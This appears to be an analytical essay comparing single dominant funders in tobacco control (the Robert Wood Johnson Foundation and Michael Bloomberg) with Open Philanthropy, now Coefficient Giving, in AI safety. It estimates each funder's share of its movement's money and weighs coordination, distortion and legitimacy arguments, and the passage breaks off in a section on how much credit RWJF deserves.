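# Single dominant funders in tobacco control and in AI safety advocacy

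## The three funders and how much of each movement they paid for

Tobacco control is the effort to reduce smoking through taxes, smoke-free laws, advertising bans and help with quitting. AI safety is a younger field of research and politics whose members try to prevent artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Advocates in both fields try to restrain a rich industry, and both movements have drawn much of their private money from one source at a time. The source for American tobacco control was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF), a health foundation endowed with Johnson & Johnson stock. The source for global tobacco control has been Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg L.P. and a former mayor of New York. The source for AI safety is a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025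 and Coefficient Giving since then. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

People disagree about whether dependence on a single funder helps or harms a movement. The extent of that dependence can be measured as the funder's share of the movement's money, but the share varies considerably with which money is counted. Bloomberg, for instance, supplies about two-thirds of international aid for tobacco control and about 6 percent of global spending on it.

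### Terms

A dominant funder is a donor that supplies so much of a movement's private money that many groups would have to shrink or close if it left. A donor that supplies half the money is not dominant if other donors are ready to replace it. Agenda control is a funder's power to decide which of a movement's goals and tactics get staff and money. A large donor does not necessarily have this power, because it can give without conditions.

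Other terms come from the political fights. Preemption means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from passing their own, usually stricter, laws. Harm reduction means offering smokers less dangerous nicotine products, such as e-cigarettes, instead of only urging them to quit. An astroturf campaign is meant to look like spontaneous citizen action, but a hidden sponsor organises and pays for it.

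American tax law lets a charity, or 501(c)(3), do only limited lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby freely and need not name most of its donors. This distinction matters because foundations are least free to give the money that most directly affects legislation, and outsiders are least able to count it. A Super PAC is even less like a charity. It is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

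Both tobacco funders faced limits on using foundation money for lobbying. RWJF could not pay for lobbying, so it required the state coalitions it supported to raise matching money elsewhere, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013), a draft history of RWJF's campaign. Bloomberg could use his own money. In 2018 and 2019 he personally gave $9.4 million to ballot campaigns against e-cigarettes in San Francisco, 84 percent of what those campaigns raised, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bloomberg’s Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping* (2021). A funder's share calculated from foundation grants alone therefore omits some political money, which may be missing from the funder's contribution or from the movement's total.

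### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation

Steven Schroeder became president of RWJF in 1990 and shifted its focus towards drugs and, above all, tobacco, an area in which the foundation had little experience. Between 1991 and 2009 it spent nearly $700 million on this work, a little under $40 million a year. Schroeder left in 2002. The next year his successor, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind down the tobacco programmes and concentrate on obesity, though some grants continued well after that.

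The foundation made hundreds of grants, some as small as $5,000. The largest sum went to statewide coalitions of health groups through a programme called SmokeLess States. Open Philanthropy gives this sum as $88 million, $99 million and $104 million in different places, presumably because its sources counted different things. About $95 million went to the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, a Washington advocacy group that opened in 1996 and later became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The rest paid mainly for policy research and for treatment to help smokers quit.

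RWJF was plainly the dominant funder among foundations. The draft history says that RWJF "really owned the cause" and names only two others, the Annie E. Casey Foundation and the California Wellness Foundation, whose contributions were limited. *Tobacco Control* (2017), a case study by Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises philanthropists, also lists those two as supporters of Tobacco-Free Kids.

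But the American movement was older than its foundation funding and had other sources of income. The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and government bodies such as the National Cancer Institute had been at work for decades when RWJF arrived. Concerned citizens paid for most of the nonsmokers' rights groups that grew up in the 1970s. By 1992, when RWJF had barely started, more than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers, and Americans' cigarette consumption had been falling since the 1960s.

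From 2000, the American Legacy Foundation spent much more than RWJF. The charity was created with part of the money from the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in which cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing. Bridgespan puts its spending from 2000 on for Truth, an advertising campaign aimed at teenagers, at more than $2 billion. That is roughly $120 million a year over the seventeen years to the case study's publication, about three times RWJF's average. The charity is now called Truth Initiative, and in 2021 The Chronicle of Philanthropy still put its yearly spending at about $100 million.

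RWJF lost first place in total spending among American anti-smoking charities about halfway through its campaign. It is less clear whether it stopped being dominant. Legacy's money bought advertising for a national campaign, which could hardly replace a lost RWJF grant for a coalition in Montana or West Virginia. The grassroots coalitions tended to fade once RWJF's funding ended, which is close to the literal test in the definition. It seems fairest to say that RWJF dominated the part of the movement that organised for state and local laws, but not the movement's total budget.

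Public money makes the foundation look smaller again. American states will spend $728.6 million on tobacco prevention and quitting programmes in fiscal 2026, by the count in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Report* (2026). The campaigners regard that as a scandalously low figure, less than a quarter of what federal health officials recommend, and it is still almost twenty times RWJF's yearly average before any allowance for inflation. (Tobacco companies, for their part, spend more than $8.6 billion a year on marketing in the United States.)

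These ratios don't measure how much credit each funder deserves for the results. In 2009, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF) commissioned an independent assessment of its tobacco work. The assessors concluded that nobody could fairly determine what share of the results was due to RWJF or any other leading funder, because the groups had worked together throughout.

### Michael Bloomberg

Bloomberg has given through pledges that each cover a few years. The first large one was $125 million in August 2006. Myers (2006) welcomed it in *Michael Bloomberg’s Unprecedented Leadership in Global Tobacco Fight* as president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Bloomberg pledged another $220 million in March 2012, which took the total past $600 million, according to Myers (2012) in *Bloomberg Philanthropies Continues its Life-Saving Leadership In Global Fight Against Tobacco*. He added $360 million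 at the end of 2016, bringing the total to nearly $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, which encompasses all his giving.

The Chronicle was still using that figure in March 2021, although Bloomberg had by then promised another $160 million for a campaign against youth vaping in the United States. The largest pledge came in February 2023, when Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $420 million over four years, with $280 million for low- and middle-income countries and $140 million for work against teenage vaping in the United States. Added to the earlier sums of nearly $1 billion and $160 million, this gives the $1.58 billion total that the organisation announced at the time.

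The latest published total is $1.6 billion since 2005. Bloomberg Philanthropies (2025) reported it at a conference in Dublin, where Bloomberg also announced a $20 million Accelerator Fund for countries where progress had stalled. These figures are best read as commitments, because the four-year pledge made in 2023 runs until about the beginning of 2027. In August 2026, the web page for his main programme, Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use*, still listed no later renewal.

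Most of the money is meant for countries where governments spend little on the problem, so it is best compared with other aid. There are two counts of this aid, about a decade apart. For *Tobacco control funding for low-income and middle-income countries*, Stoklosa and Ross (2014) built a database of 1,389 payments by 30 donors between 2000 and 2012. They found that aid for tobacco control had levelled off at $68.2 million in 2011, and that Bloomberg's initiative and the Gates Foundation together provided nearly half of it.

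The later count shows far more concentration. *Tracking NCD Funding Flows* (Nguenha 2024) used the aid records that donors report to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and found $393 million for tobacco control from 2018 to 2021. Philanthropies supplied 97 percent of it: 69 percent came from Bloomberg and 28 percent from the Gates Foundation. Governments therefore gave at most about 3 percent. Bloomberg's share comes to $271 million, or $68 million a year, about as much as all thirty donors together had given in 2011.

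The two counts do not match perfectly. The OECD records leave out donors from non-member countries and miss some other flows, so Bloomberg's true share may be somewhat below 69 percent. Nguenha works for the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a network of campaigning groups that wants governments to give more, and finding that they give almost nothing helps its case. Still, she took the numbers from a standard public source, and no plausible correction would bring Bloomberg's share down to an ordinary level. If Bloomberg left, the remaining donors would have to more than triple their giving to replace the lost money.

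The Gates Foundation is the only donor in a position to try. It has committed $498 million since 2008, according to the foundation's *Tobacco Control*, and it divides the work with Bloomberg by region. That makes it a second source of funding, but not quite an independent one, since a group in a region left to Bloomberg cannot assume that Gates will fund it.

Bloomberg's share is smaller when measured against all spending on tobacco control. Nguenha cites an estimate from the secretariat of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty that national and international tobacco control programmes together have about $1.2 billion a year to spend. Bloomberg's $68 million is about 6 percent of that. But much of the $1.2 billion is what governments spend on their own programmes, and campaigners pressing a reluctant health ministry for a new law can hardly rely on that ministry to fund them. For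 them, the aid total is more relevant, and by that measure "dominant" describes Bloomberg better than it describes RWJF.

Of the $393 million in aid, donors assigned $306 million to global programmes and only $33 million to individual countries. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids lists itself among Bloomberg's main partners, along with the World Health Organization, the Johns Hopkins school of public health named after him, the CDC Foundation (a charity that supports the main American public health agency) and the health organisation Vital Strategies. A local group can therefore depend on Bloomberg through one or two intermediaries.

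### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Tuna and Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became a separate organisation in 2017. According to a Forbes India profile of Tuna, Moskovitz made the fortune, Good Ventures and a set of donor-advised funds pay out most of the money, and Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the grants. The couple took their method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they are estimated to do the most good per dollar, although Tuna prefers to stress its ideas over its label.

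By late 2025 they had given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in the last fiscal year. Global health had received the largest share. They still had about $21 billion, roughly half in Good Ventures and half held by Moskovitz personally.

They began giving on AI around 2015, with $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Californian nonprofit. In 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. By November 2025 that stake was worth an estimated $500 million, and the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest, since they were also the main donors to a movement that wants to restrain AI companies.

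The organisation changed its name in November 2025 to signal that it now works for several donors. Other billionaires, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, had committed more than $200 million to its initiatives that year. However, the two funds they helped start deal with lead poisoning and economic growth. On the public evidence, the sources of money for AI safety had not changed when the name did.

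How much of the field does Coefficient pay for? Public figures, some firm and some little better than guesses, exist for eleven grantmakers. For 2025 Coefficient's published AI safety grants come to about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures $30 million, the science funder Schmidt Sciences $10 million and Manifund, an online grant platform, $6 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund have published no firm yearly totals, and $10 million and $3 million are reasonable annual rates for them. The remaining three made no grants in 2025. The share is then:

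400 ÷ (400 + 60 + 35 + 30 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 3) = 400 ÷ 554 ≈ 72%

For 2026 the expected sums are much larger nearly everywhere. Coefficient's is $1 billion and Longview's $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, enters with $250 million, and Macroscopic rises to $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund stands at $30 million and Schmidt Sciences at $20 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors, adds $20 million and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make grants, $4 million. With the other three small funds at their earlier rates:

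1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 350 + 250 + 100 + 30 + 20 + 20 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 3) = 1,000 ÷ 1,793 ≈ 56%

That would be a fall of sixteen percentage points in a year, if everyone gives as expected. The reliability of these percentages is worth checking, because some defects in the data are more serious than others.

Double counting is the smallest of these problems. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons gets money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Excluding all four funds that may include money already counted elsewhere changes Coefficient's share to 74 percent for 2025 and 57 percent for 2026.

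Missing grants affect the estimate a little more. Coefficient does not publish all its grants, and the $400 million covers only those on its public list. Every extra $50 million of unlisted AI grants would add about two percentage points to its 2025 share. Other donors may also have unlisted grants, which would lower that share. The tally excludes government spending on AI safety and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

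The 2026 figures are the weakest. The Longview figure is double its total for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is extrapolated from $130 million in grants so far. If neither gave any more after those counts, Coefficient's share would be 67 percent. If Coefficient only repeated its 2025 giving while everyone else met expectations, its share would be 34 percent. Its 2026 share is therefore very uncertain, but the other funders' combined giving still looks set to grow faster than Coefficient's, from $154 million to about $800 million.

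The label fits Coefficient for 2025, at least. The other donors would have had to give 3.6 times as much to replace it, which is slightly worse than tobacco control's position without Bloomberg. They would also have had to make larger grants. Coefficient's 226 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's 234 averaged about $26,000, and an organisation with thirty employees cannot easily cover its budget with small grants. Coefficient also employs about 70 of the roughly 110 people who work on AI safety grants at these eleven funders, so most of the staff who could assess a large request work there.

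These totals cover all of AI safety, and most of that is probably research and training. The comparison with tobacco requires the share of money for policy work and advocacy, which nobody can estimate reliably from public information. Coefficient's $400 million combines a fund for AI with one for global catastrophic risks in general, and that division doesn't separate research from lobbying. The unlisted money also likely includes funding for political work, because the law allows advocacy groups to keep some funding information private.

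There is no good reason to assume that Coefficient's share of advocacy money is also 72 percent. It could be higher or a good deal lower. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, so its share would be smaller if only advocacy were counted. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so his fund, at $35 million, may well provide a larger share of advocacy money than of the total.

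The shares below have different denominators and should not be ranked against one another.

| Funder | Years | Sums | Share | Main recipients | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJF | 1991–2009 | Nearly $700 million | No overall figure; far ahead of other foundations, but behind the American Legacy Foundation in yearly spending from 2000 | State coalitions (about $100 million); Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (about $95 million); policy research; treatment programmes | American Legacy Foundation; state and federal government; American Cancer Society and other health charities |
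| Michael Bloomberg | 2005 to the present | About $1.6 billion committed by 2025 | 69% of tobacco control aid recorded by the OECD, 2018–2021; about 6% of all tobacco control spending worldwide | World Health Organization; Johns Hopkins; CDC Foundation; Vital Strategies; Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | Gates Foundation (28% of the same aid); governments' spending at home |
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | About 2015 to the present | About $400 million in listed AI safety grants in 2025; $1 billion expected in 2026 | About 72% of listed AI safety giving in 2025; about 56% expected in 2026; share of advocacy money unknown | Safety research; training groups such as BlueDot Impact; policy organisations | Longview Philanthropy; OpenAI Foundation; Macroscopic Ventures; Survival and Flourishing Fund |

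## Three views of a movement with one main funder

People draw three different conclusions from funding shares like these. On the coordination view, one rich and patient donor lets a scattered movement act as a whole. On the distortion view, such a donor bends the movement towards the donor's own judgement, even when the donor means well. On the legitimacy view, the donor has bought a project of its own, which the staff present to legislators as something the public wants.

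### A scattered movement needs one patient donor

The first argument for having one main funder is that the tobacco industry has far more money than the movement. Cigarette companies spent $5.7 billion on advertising and promotion in 1997 and $12.5 billion in 2002, according to government figures in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005). RWJF spent an average of about 0.3 percent of the 2002 figure each year. "We were like Afghan rebels shooting darts at Russian tanks," Joe Marx, the foundation's spokesman, told the Chronicle. He said the movement had no well-financed source of communications, advocacy and policy research before RWJF set up its national centre.

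The case for a single donor is that the parts of a campaign are of little use without each other. In February 2005 the *American Journal of Public Health* published an RWJF-funded study of how many lives states would save if they all spent the recommended amount on preventing smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had already worked with the researchers to get a figure for each state. On the day of publication it sent local advocates news releases with their state's figure. Coverage in New York led to an invitation for Matthew Myers, the Campaign's president, to present the findings to a legislative committee. Myers said that if RWJF had funded only the research, four scientists would have seen it.

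Economists would call research, a press office and local coalitions complements, meaning that each raises the value of the others. A donor who pays only for research sees little result and may reasonably stop, while one who pays for all three sees the whole return and has a reason to continue. Several donors could agree to share the cost, but each would then depend on the others to stay. This is probably the best argument for concentration, because it holds even if the donor is no wiser than anyone else.

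The funder's patience matters too. RWJF gave the Campaign $20 million in 1996 and another $50 million in 1999, spread over five years, which covered about two-thirds of its annual budget. William Corr, the executive director, said that the Campaign had therefore never built much of a fundraising department. That left its staff free to work on tobacco, but Corr was explaining why they now had to start raising money. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who is mostly critical of big philanthropy, makes a general case for patient funding that he calls the discovery argument. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he argues that foundations can take risks over a longer period than businesses or elected officials can.

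Bridgespan adds that new opportunities for local action were becoming scarce by the 1990s, and RWJF's money helped campaigners move on to statewide taxes and sales restrictions. But Bridgespan drew its lessons from fifteen initiatives that had all succeeded, so they can't show how often large donors back failures. Local campaigners had also achieved more than Marx suggests. Groups such as Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights had coached local leaders city by city, helping to pass hundreds of early ordinances. A supporter of the coordination view can answer that states may preempt local laws, so a movement that is strong only locally can lose a great deal in one state vote.

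A dominant funder can also leave many decisions to others. Leslie Crutchfield, who has written a book on why some movements succeed, argues in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The ‘Warping Effects’ of Philanthropy* (2020) that the most successful movements of the past half-century had donors who shared power with loose state and local networks. One of her examples is RWJF, which funded coalitions in 40 states. This is the most defensible version of the coordination view, but it depends on the donor choosing to share power it could keep.

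### The problem of a single buyer

A monopsony is a market with one buyer. The usual example is a mining town where the mine is the only employer and pays low wages because the miners have nowhere else to work. A dominant funder has similar power over the groups that want its grants. The analogy is imperfect because the funder isn't trying to get advocacy cheaply, but the groups still have no other buyer, and that affects them however generous the funder is.

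One effect of having a single funder is that its mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder wrongly turns down 30 percent of the good projects it sees. If it is the only funder, those projects go unfunded. If a second, equally skilled funder judges the same projects independently, only 9 percent of the good ones (0.3 × 0.3) will be turned down by both.

Applicants also adapt to what they think the funder prefers. When one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives, its managers will ask what the funder would think of a plan, perhaps before they ask whether the plan is any good. This can happen without the funder demanding anything, and the funder may never hear about the ideas that applicants dropped in advance.

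Critics have a stronger reason to keep quiet when a movement has one main funder, because an organization can survive losing one of five grants but would close if it lost its only one. Reich told Carver (2020), in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, that running a foundation is like having academic tenure without the peer review. He thinks that people flatter philanthropists in every social setting and that more criticism would make philanthropists bolder. If he is right, a dominant funder gets the least candid advice in the field, even though its errors do the most harm.

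This implies that when new money reaches a field, creating a second funder as large as the dominant one is better than doubling the dominant one, though it doesn't require the dominant funder to shrink.

The reply is that a second funder would duplicate staff and lose expertise. Few people can judge a technical research proposal or a lobbying plan, and Coefficient already employs most of those who do this work in AI safety. A new funder would have to hire them away or accept worse decisions for some years. Two funders may also pay for the same project by mistake, or spend time avoiding this. And if both hire from the same small circle, their errors will tend to coincide, which moves the 9 percent in the example back towards 30.

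More funders also give a bad project more chances. If each funder wrongly accepts 10 percent of harmful proposals, two independent funders let through 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent and three let through 27 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. This is a serious worry in AI safety, where a clumsy campaign or a risky line of research might do damage that other groups cannot repair. But it is mainly an argument against having dozens of funders who never talk to each other. A few funders who share their assessments can warn one another about bad ideas, while a lone funder has no peer to warn it. The disagreement is largely about whether a field loses more from good projects that go unfunded or from bad ones that get funded.

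### How foundations change movements

The distortion view is that funders' money can influence a movement's decisions. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, calls this process "movement capture" when private funders influence civil rights organisations. Funders can tie a grant to a new goal or make an existing goal more prominent. She expects them to have most influence early in an organisation's life, when other funders are scarce, or when its finances are shaky. This is a much weaker claim than the one that *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage* (Bhargava, 2026) attributes to philanthropy's fiercest critics, who believe that foundations deliberately thwart systemic change.

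Her case is the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation founded in 1909. In its early decades it prioritised fighting lynching and mob violence. It relied on small contributions from members, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000 before the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, took an interest. In 1930 the Fund's board voted 6–5 to give $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing. The 19-page plan contained only two small references to the campaign against racial violence. Walter White of the NAACP had redrafted the proposal along lines suggested by Morris Ernst of the Garland Fund, and told Ernst he had "no pride of authorship" in it.

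The Depression then shrank the Fund's assets, and the programme narrowed to education. Francis also coded the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940. She explains in the Niskanen Center's *How Philanthropy Diverts Social Movements* (2019) that racial violence took up much of the discussion until the late 1920s, and that education took up more from about 1930, when the Fund decided to pay for it.

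John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, reads the same grant differently. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025), he treats the lawsuits as a central strategy of the movement itself, meant to help black workers organise by educating them and protecting them from violence. He once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, but in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* he gives up that claim and describes a "mutual remaking" in which black and labour organisations learned from each other. Other scholars think the NAACP simply changed its priorities to stay solvent. Francis considers this explanation incomplete because it leaves out the racial hierarchy between white funders and black leaders.

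Both historians connect the grant with the lawsuits that ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. So a movement may win a major victory even if a funder has captured it. Likewise, we can't conclude from a fall in smoking that RWJF or Bloomberg left advocates free to choose their own goals.

How far Francis's theory applies beyond civil rights is uncertain. Her explanation relies heavily on racial hierarchy, which has no obvious counterpart between Coefficient and AI researchers, or between RWJF and the American Cancer Society. Her point about timing does carry over, and it suggests that AI safety, which was young when Moskovitz and Tuna began giving, is more exposed than American tobacco control was.

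According to an older idea, the channeling thesis, a funder picks moderate groups from those that already exist, they grow, and the movement as a whole becomes more moderate without any group changing its views. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, summarises a 1986 study by Jenkins and Eckert that compared newspaper records of civil rights protest with funding data. Protest came first and outside money followed, most of it for moderate organisations. But some donors knowingly supported militants, and the money did not seem to distract activists from the Black Power agenda. Militancy may even have helped the moderates raise money, as Haines had argued in 1984. If channeling happens in tobacco control or AI safety, grantees could truthfully say that nobody told them what to do.

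When a funder refuses to pay for a tactic, groups do not always use it less. Witt compares a movement's tactics to the ingredients of a pie crust. A baker who gets cheaper flour keeps to the recipe and makes more pie, which takes more of the other ingredients too. If a foundation pays for research but not for lobbying, as RWJF did, a group can move money from other sources into lobbying, unless the foundation is its only funder.

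### A donor's project presented as public demand

A legitimacy critic would object to a dominant funder even if it made no mistakes and never pressured a grantee. Legislators listen to a movement partly because they take its size as evidence of how many citizens care. Members who pay dues and attend hearings provide that evidence, but paid staff in a national office don't, because one rich person can decide to fund them all. When those staff speak in the public's name, legislators give the donor the attention they meant to give thousands of voters.

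Reich, drawing on democratic theory, told Carver that big philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, which conflicts with the expectation that citizens have an equal say. A foundation has no shareholders, and voters can't remove it. Taxpayers, including those who oppose a cause, also help pay for it, because an American donor in the top tax bracket gets a 37 percent subsidy on gifts to charity. Pointing to good results doesn't answer his objection, because people disagree about which results are good, just as they disagree about politicians.

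Bloomberg's case makes this argument harder to reject. During his presidential campaign, he said he was incorruptible because he didn't need other people's money. Reich replied that Bloomberg was also asking voters to believe that his money didn't influence the people who took it, and pointed out that several mayors who endorsed him had received grants from his foundation.

Sociologists use the neutral term "professional movement" for the kind of organisation that worries these critics, in which paid staff do the work and the money comes from grants or from "paper" members who neither take part nor control anything. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had some of these features. In 2005 it was spending about a quarter of its budget on building a network of supporters and had found 350,000 of them online, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A legitimacy critic would object that the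 organisation was set up first and recruited its supporters afterwards. A defender of the campaign would say that the 350,000 people and their opinions were real, whoever paid to find them.

Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that critics of AI safety also call it "top down". One defender of effective altruism told her that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires worry about catastrophe. That is a fair answer to the charge that donors manufactured the public's fears. But it also partly supports the legitimacy critic, because the groups may be lobbying about a different problem from the one that bothers most voters.

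Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodies Reich by treating authors as the unaccountable elite, since they are richer and better educated than most people, nobody elected them, and their books shape policy. The parody is a good answer to the idea that unequal influence is illegitimate in itself, but it doesn't answer a complaint about concealment, because a book has its author's name on the cover. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* objects that critics like Reich define accountability too formally, since even unelected judges respond to public opinion.

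In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich proposes keeping foundations but judging them by what they add to discovery and to pluralism, by which he means that the government is not alone in deciding what counts as a public good. A dominant funder could pass this test as a counterweight to government but fail it within its own field, where its views are the orthodoxy.

Supporters of Bloomberg and Moskovitz answer on practical grounds that without the two men's money, legislators would hear mostly from the companies rather than hear the public's undistorted voice. A legitimacy critic can reply that this is a reason to limit both donor and company money, but that does little to help an advocate who faces a vote next month.

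### Five questions that separate the views

Each view leads to different expectations about what the history of these movements should contain.

| Question | Coordination view | Distortion view | Legitimacy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can one large funder coordinate? | Research, coalitions and a national office win things together that they could not win apart | Coordination works, but the whole movement also makes the funder's mistakes at once | Joint action rarely extends beyond paid staff |
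| Who decides which strategies get funded? | Local groups choose, and the funder backs what they have tested | Tactics that the funder dislikes lack staff even where many advocates favour them; moderate groups grow fastest | The agenda follows the donor's interests and departs from the public's |
| Can grantees disagree with their funder? | They disagree openly and keep their grants | Open criticism comes mostly from people without the funder's money | Grantees repeat the donor's position even when their supporters object |
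| What happens when the funder changes course or new donors arrive? | Work slows, but laws and institutions survive; new donors make coordination harder | Many groups shrink together, and survivors adapt to the next funder; new donors widen the range of tactics | Activity stops where the money stops |
| Are the movements astroturf? | Accusations come mainly from the industry and fail where funding is open and members are real | Dependence makes the accusation believable even when public support is real | Records show hidden sponsors, or support that exists only where the donor pays |

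Under all three views, activity should fall when a dominant funder leaves, so a fall does little to show which view is right. A better test is whether members keep paying dues and volunteers keep attending council meetings. Silence among grantees is also ambiguous, because they may be quiet out of contentment or fear. Distinguishing the two requires an issue on which experts in the field are known to disagree with the funder, as some do with Bloomberg over e-cigarettes.

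## What one large funder can coordinate

RWJF's tobacco programme is the best available test of the coordination view. The foundation funded research, coalitions and a national office at the same time, and later funded evaluations of what they had achieved.

### How RWJF's programmes fitted together

RWJF started with research. In the early 1990s most academics who studied tobacco measured how many people smoked and got cancer, and few studied which laws reduced smoking. In January 1992 the foundation's trustees approved $5 million over two years for policy studies, according to Open Philanthropy's draft history, and the money paid for 22 projects. Frank Chaloupka, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, used one of these grants to show that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults. Campaigners could now argue for a cigarette tax as a way to protect children.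 Another researcher, John Slade, searched court records, patents and industry newsletters for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration cited his extensive commentary in 1996, when it proposed to regulate nicotine.

RWJF next funded state coalitions through SmokeLess States, which began in 1993 with $10 million and made its first grants to 19 states the following year. Most of those states were getting no tobacco-control money from the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, so RWJF was partly filling gaps they had left. The programme eventually reached 48 states, the District of Columbia and the city of Tucson. At first the coalitions also ran education and treatment projects, but in 1996 the trustees told them to concentrate on advocacy. From 2000 they could work only on policy, which meant higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free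 laws and insurance coverage for smokers who wanted to quit. RWJF offered up to $44 million in competitive grants for this last phase, according to *SmokeLess States*, a conference abstract on the new policy.

A coalition could spend RWJF's money on publishing Chaloupka's findings or training volunteers, but it had to use matching money raised elsewhere to lobby for a tax bill. Much of that matching money came from the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association, according to Gerlach and Larkin's *The SmokeLess States Program* (2005). RWJF kept a similar rule in a smaller successor programme, whose grantees had to raise "unrestricted" funds, according to its *Leveraging Policy Advocacy Skills to Tackle the Nation’s Toughest Health Challenges*. A group can spend unrestricted money on lobbying. The matching rule also meant that no coalition could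 depend on RWJF alone, because other donors had to pay for the lobbying.

RWJF also set up the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids to counter the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body. The centre handled national press and strategy and gave technical help to the states. It also joined the 1997 settlement talks with the industry, which many other campaigners opposed. After the 1998 settlement, it went back to helping states seek tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws.

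A tax campaign could get its main argument from an economist, its local organisers from a coalition and its press materials from an office, all funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and its lobbying budget from a cancer charity. In Montana, for example, the coalition helped organise a campaign that raised the cigarette tax from 18 to 70 cents a pack.

The coalitions' methods varied. In Kentucky, where tobacco brought in 23 percent of farm revenue, a campaign for a state smoking ban was unlikely to succeed. The coalition there used disability law to persuade a large arts centre and the state fairground's hall to ban smoking indoors. RWJF had chosen the goals, but it evidently left local groups some room to decide how to pursue them.

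### What the coalitions won

The programme's own results report, which Open Philanthropy's draft quotes at length, lists tax increases in 35 SmokeLess States. The average increase was 51.3 cents a pack, and five states added a dollar or more. RWJF had wanted combined state and federal tobacco taxes to double by 2005, and the states in the programme reached that goal by 2003. Ten states passed smoke-free laws, and seven of those laws covered all workplaces, including restaurants and bars.

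Eight coalitions defeated or blocked preemption bills, and four states repealed preemption laws wholly or in part. These victories mattered because some 1,500 counties, cities and towns passed strong smoke-free ordinances in this period, and a single state preemption law could have cancelled all of those in its state. They are easy to undervalue because blocking a bill produces no visible change.

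The coalitions had much less success with the Master Settlement Agreement. They are credited with securing at least $10 million of its $206 billion for tobacco prevention.

Figures for the programme's cost over eleven years range from $88 million in the results report to $104 million in the foundation's 2011 evaluation. Bridgespan gives $135 million, but in 2017 dollars, and inflation could explain most of that difference. None of these totals is large for the number of groups involved. If all 50 coalitions had received money for the full eleven years, each would have averaged $160,000 a year using the lowest total, or about $189,000 using the evaluation's, which is enough for a small office.

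The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to conduct the 2011 evaluation. To estimate how the new policies affected health, the Center asked Chaloupka to run SimSmoke, a computer model of smoking in the population. The model compares the number of people who would smoke if policies had stayed as they were in 1993 with the number who smoke under the policies governments adopted.

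In *Smokers and Smoking-Related Deaths*, Chaloupka (2011) estimated that the policies had reduced the number of smokers in 2010 by 5.3 million. They had already prevented about 60,000 deaths, by his estimate, and would prevent 2.1 million by 2063 if they stayed in force. He attributed 3.7 million of the reduction in smokers to higher prices and 1.7 million to smoke-free laws. (These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some people would have stopped under either policy.) The limitations he lists all suggest that the estimates are too low. For instance, the model leaves out advertising campaigns and local laws, including some large city taxes in New York and Chicago.

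### How much credit RWJF deserves

SimSmoke estimates how taxes and smoking bans affected smoking, but not how RWJF affected those policies, which is harder to estimate.

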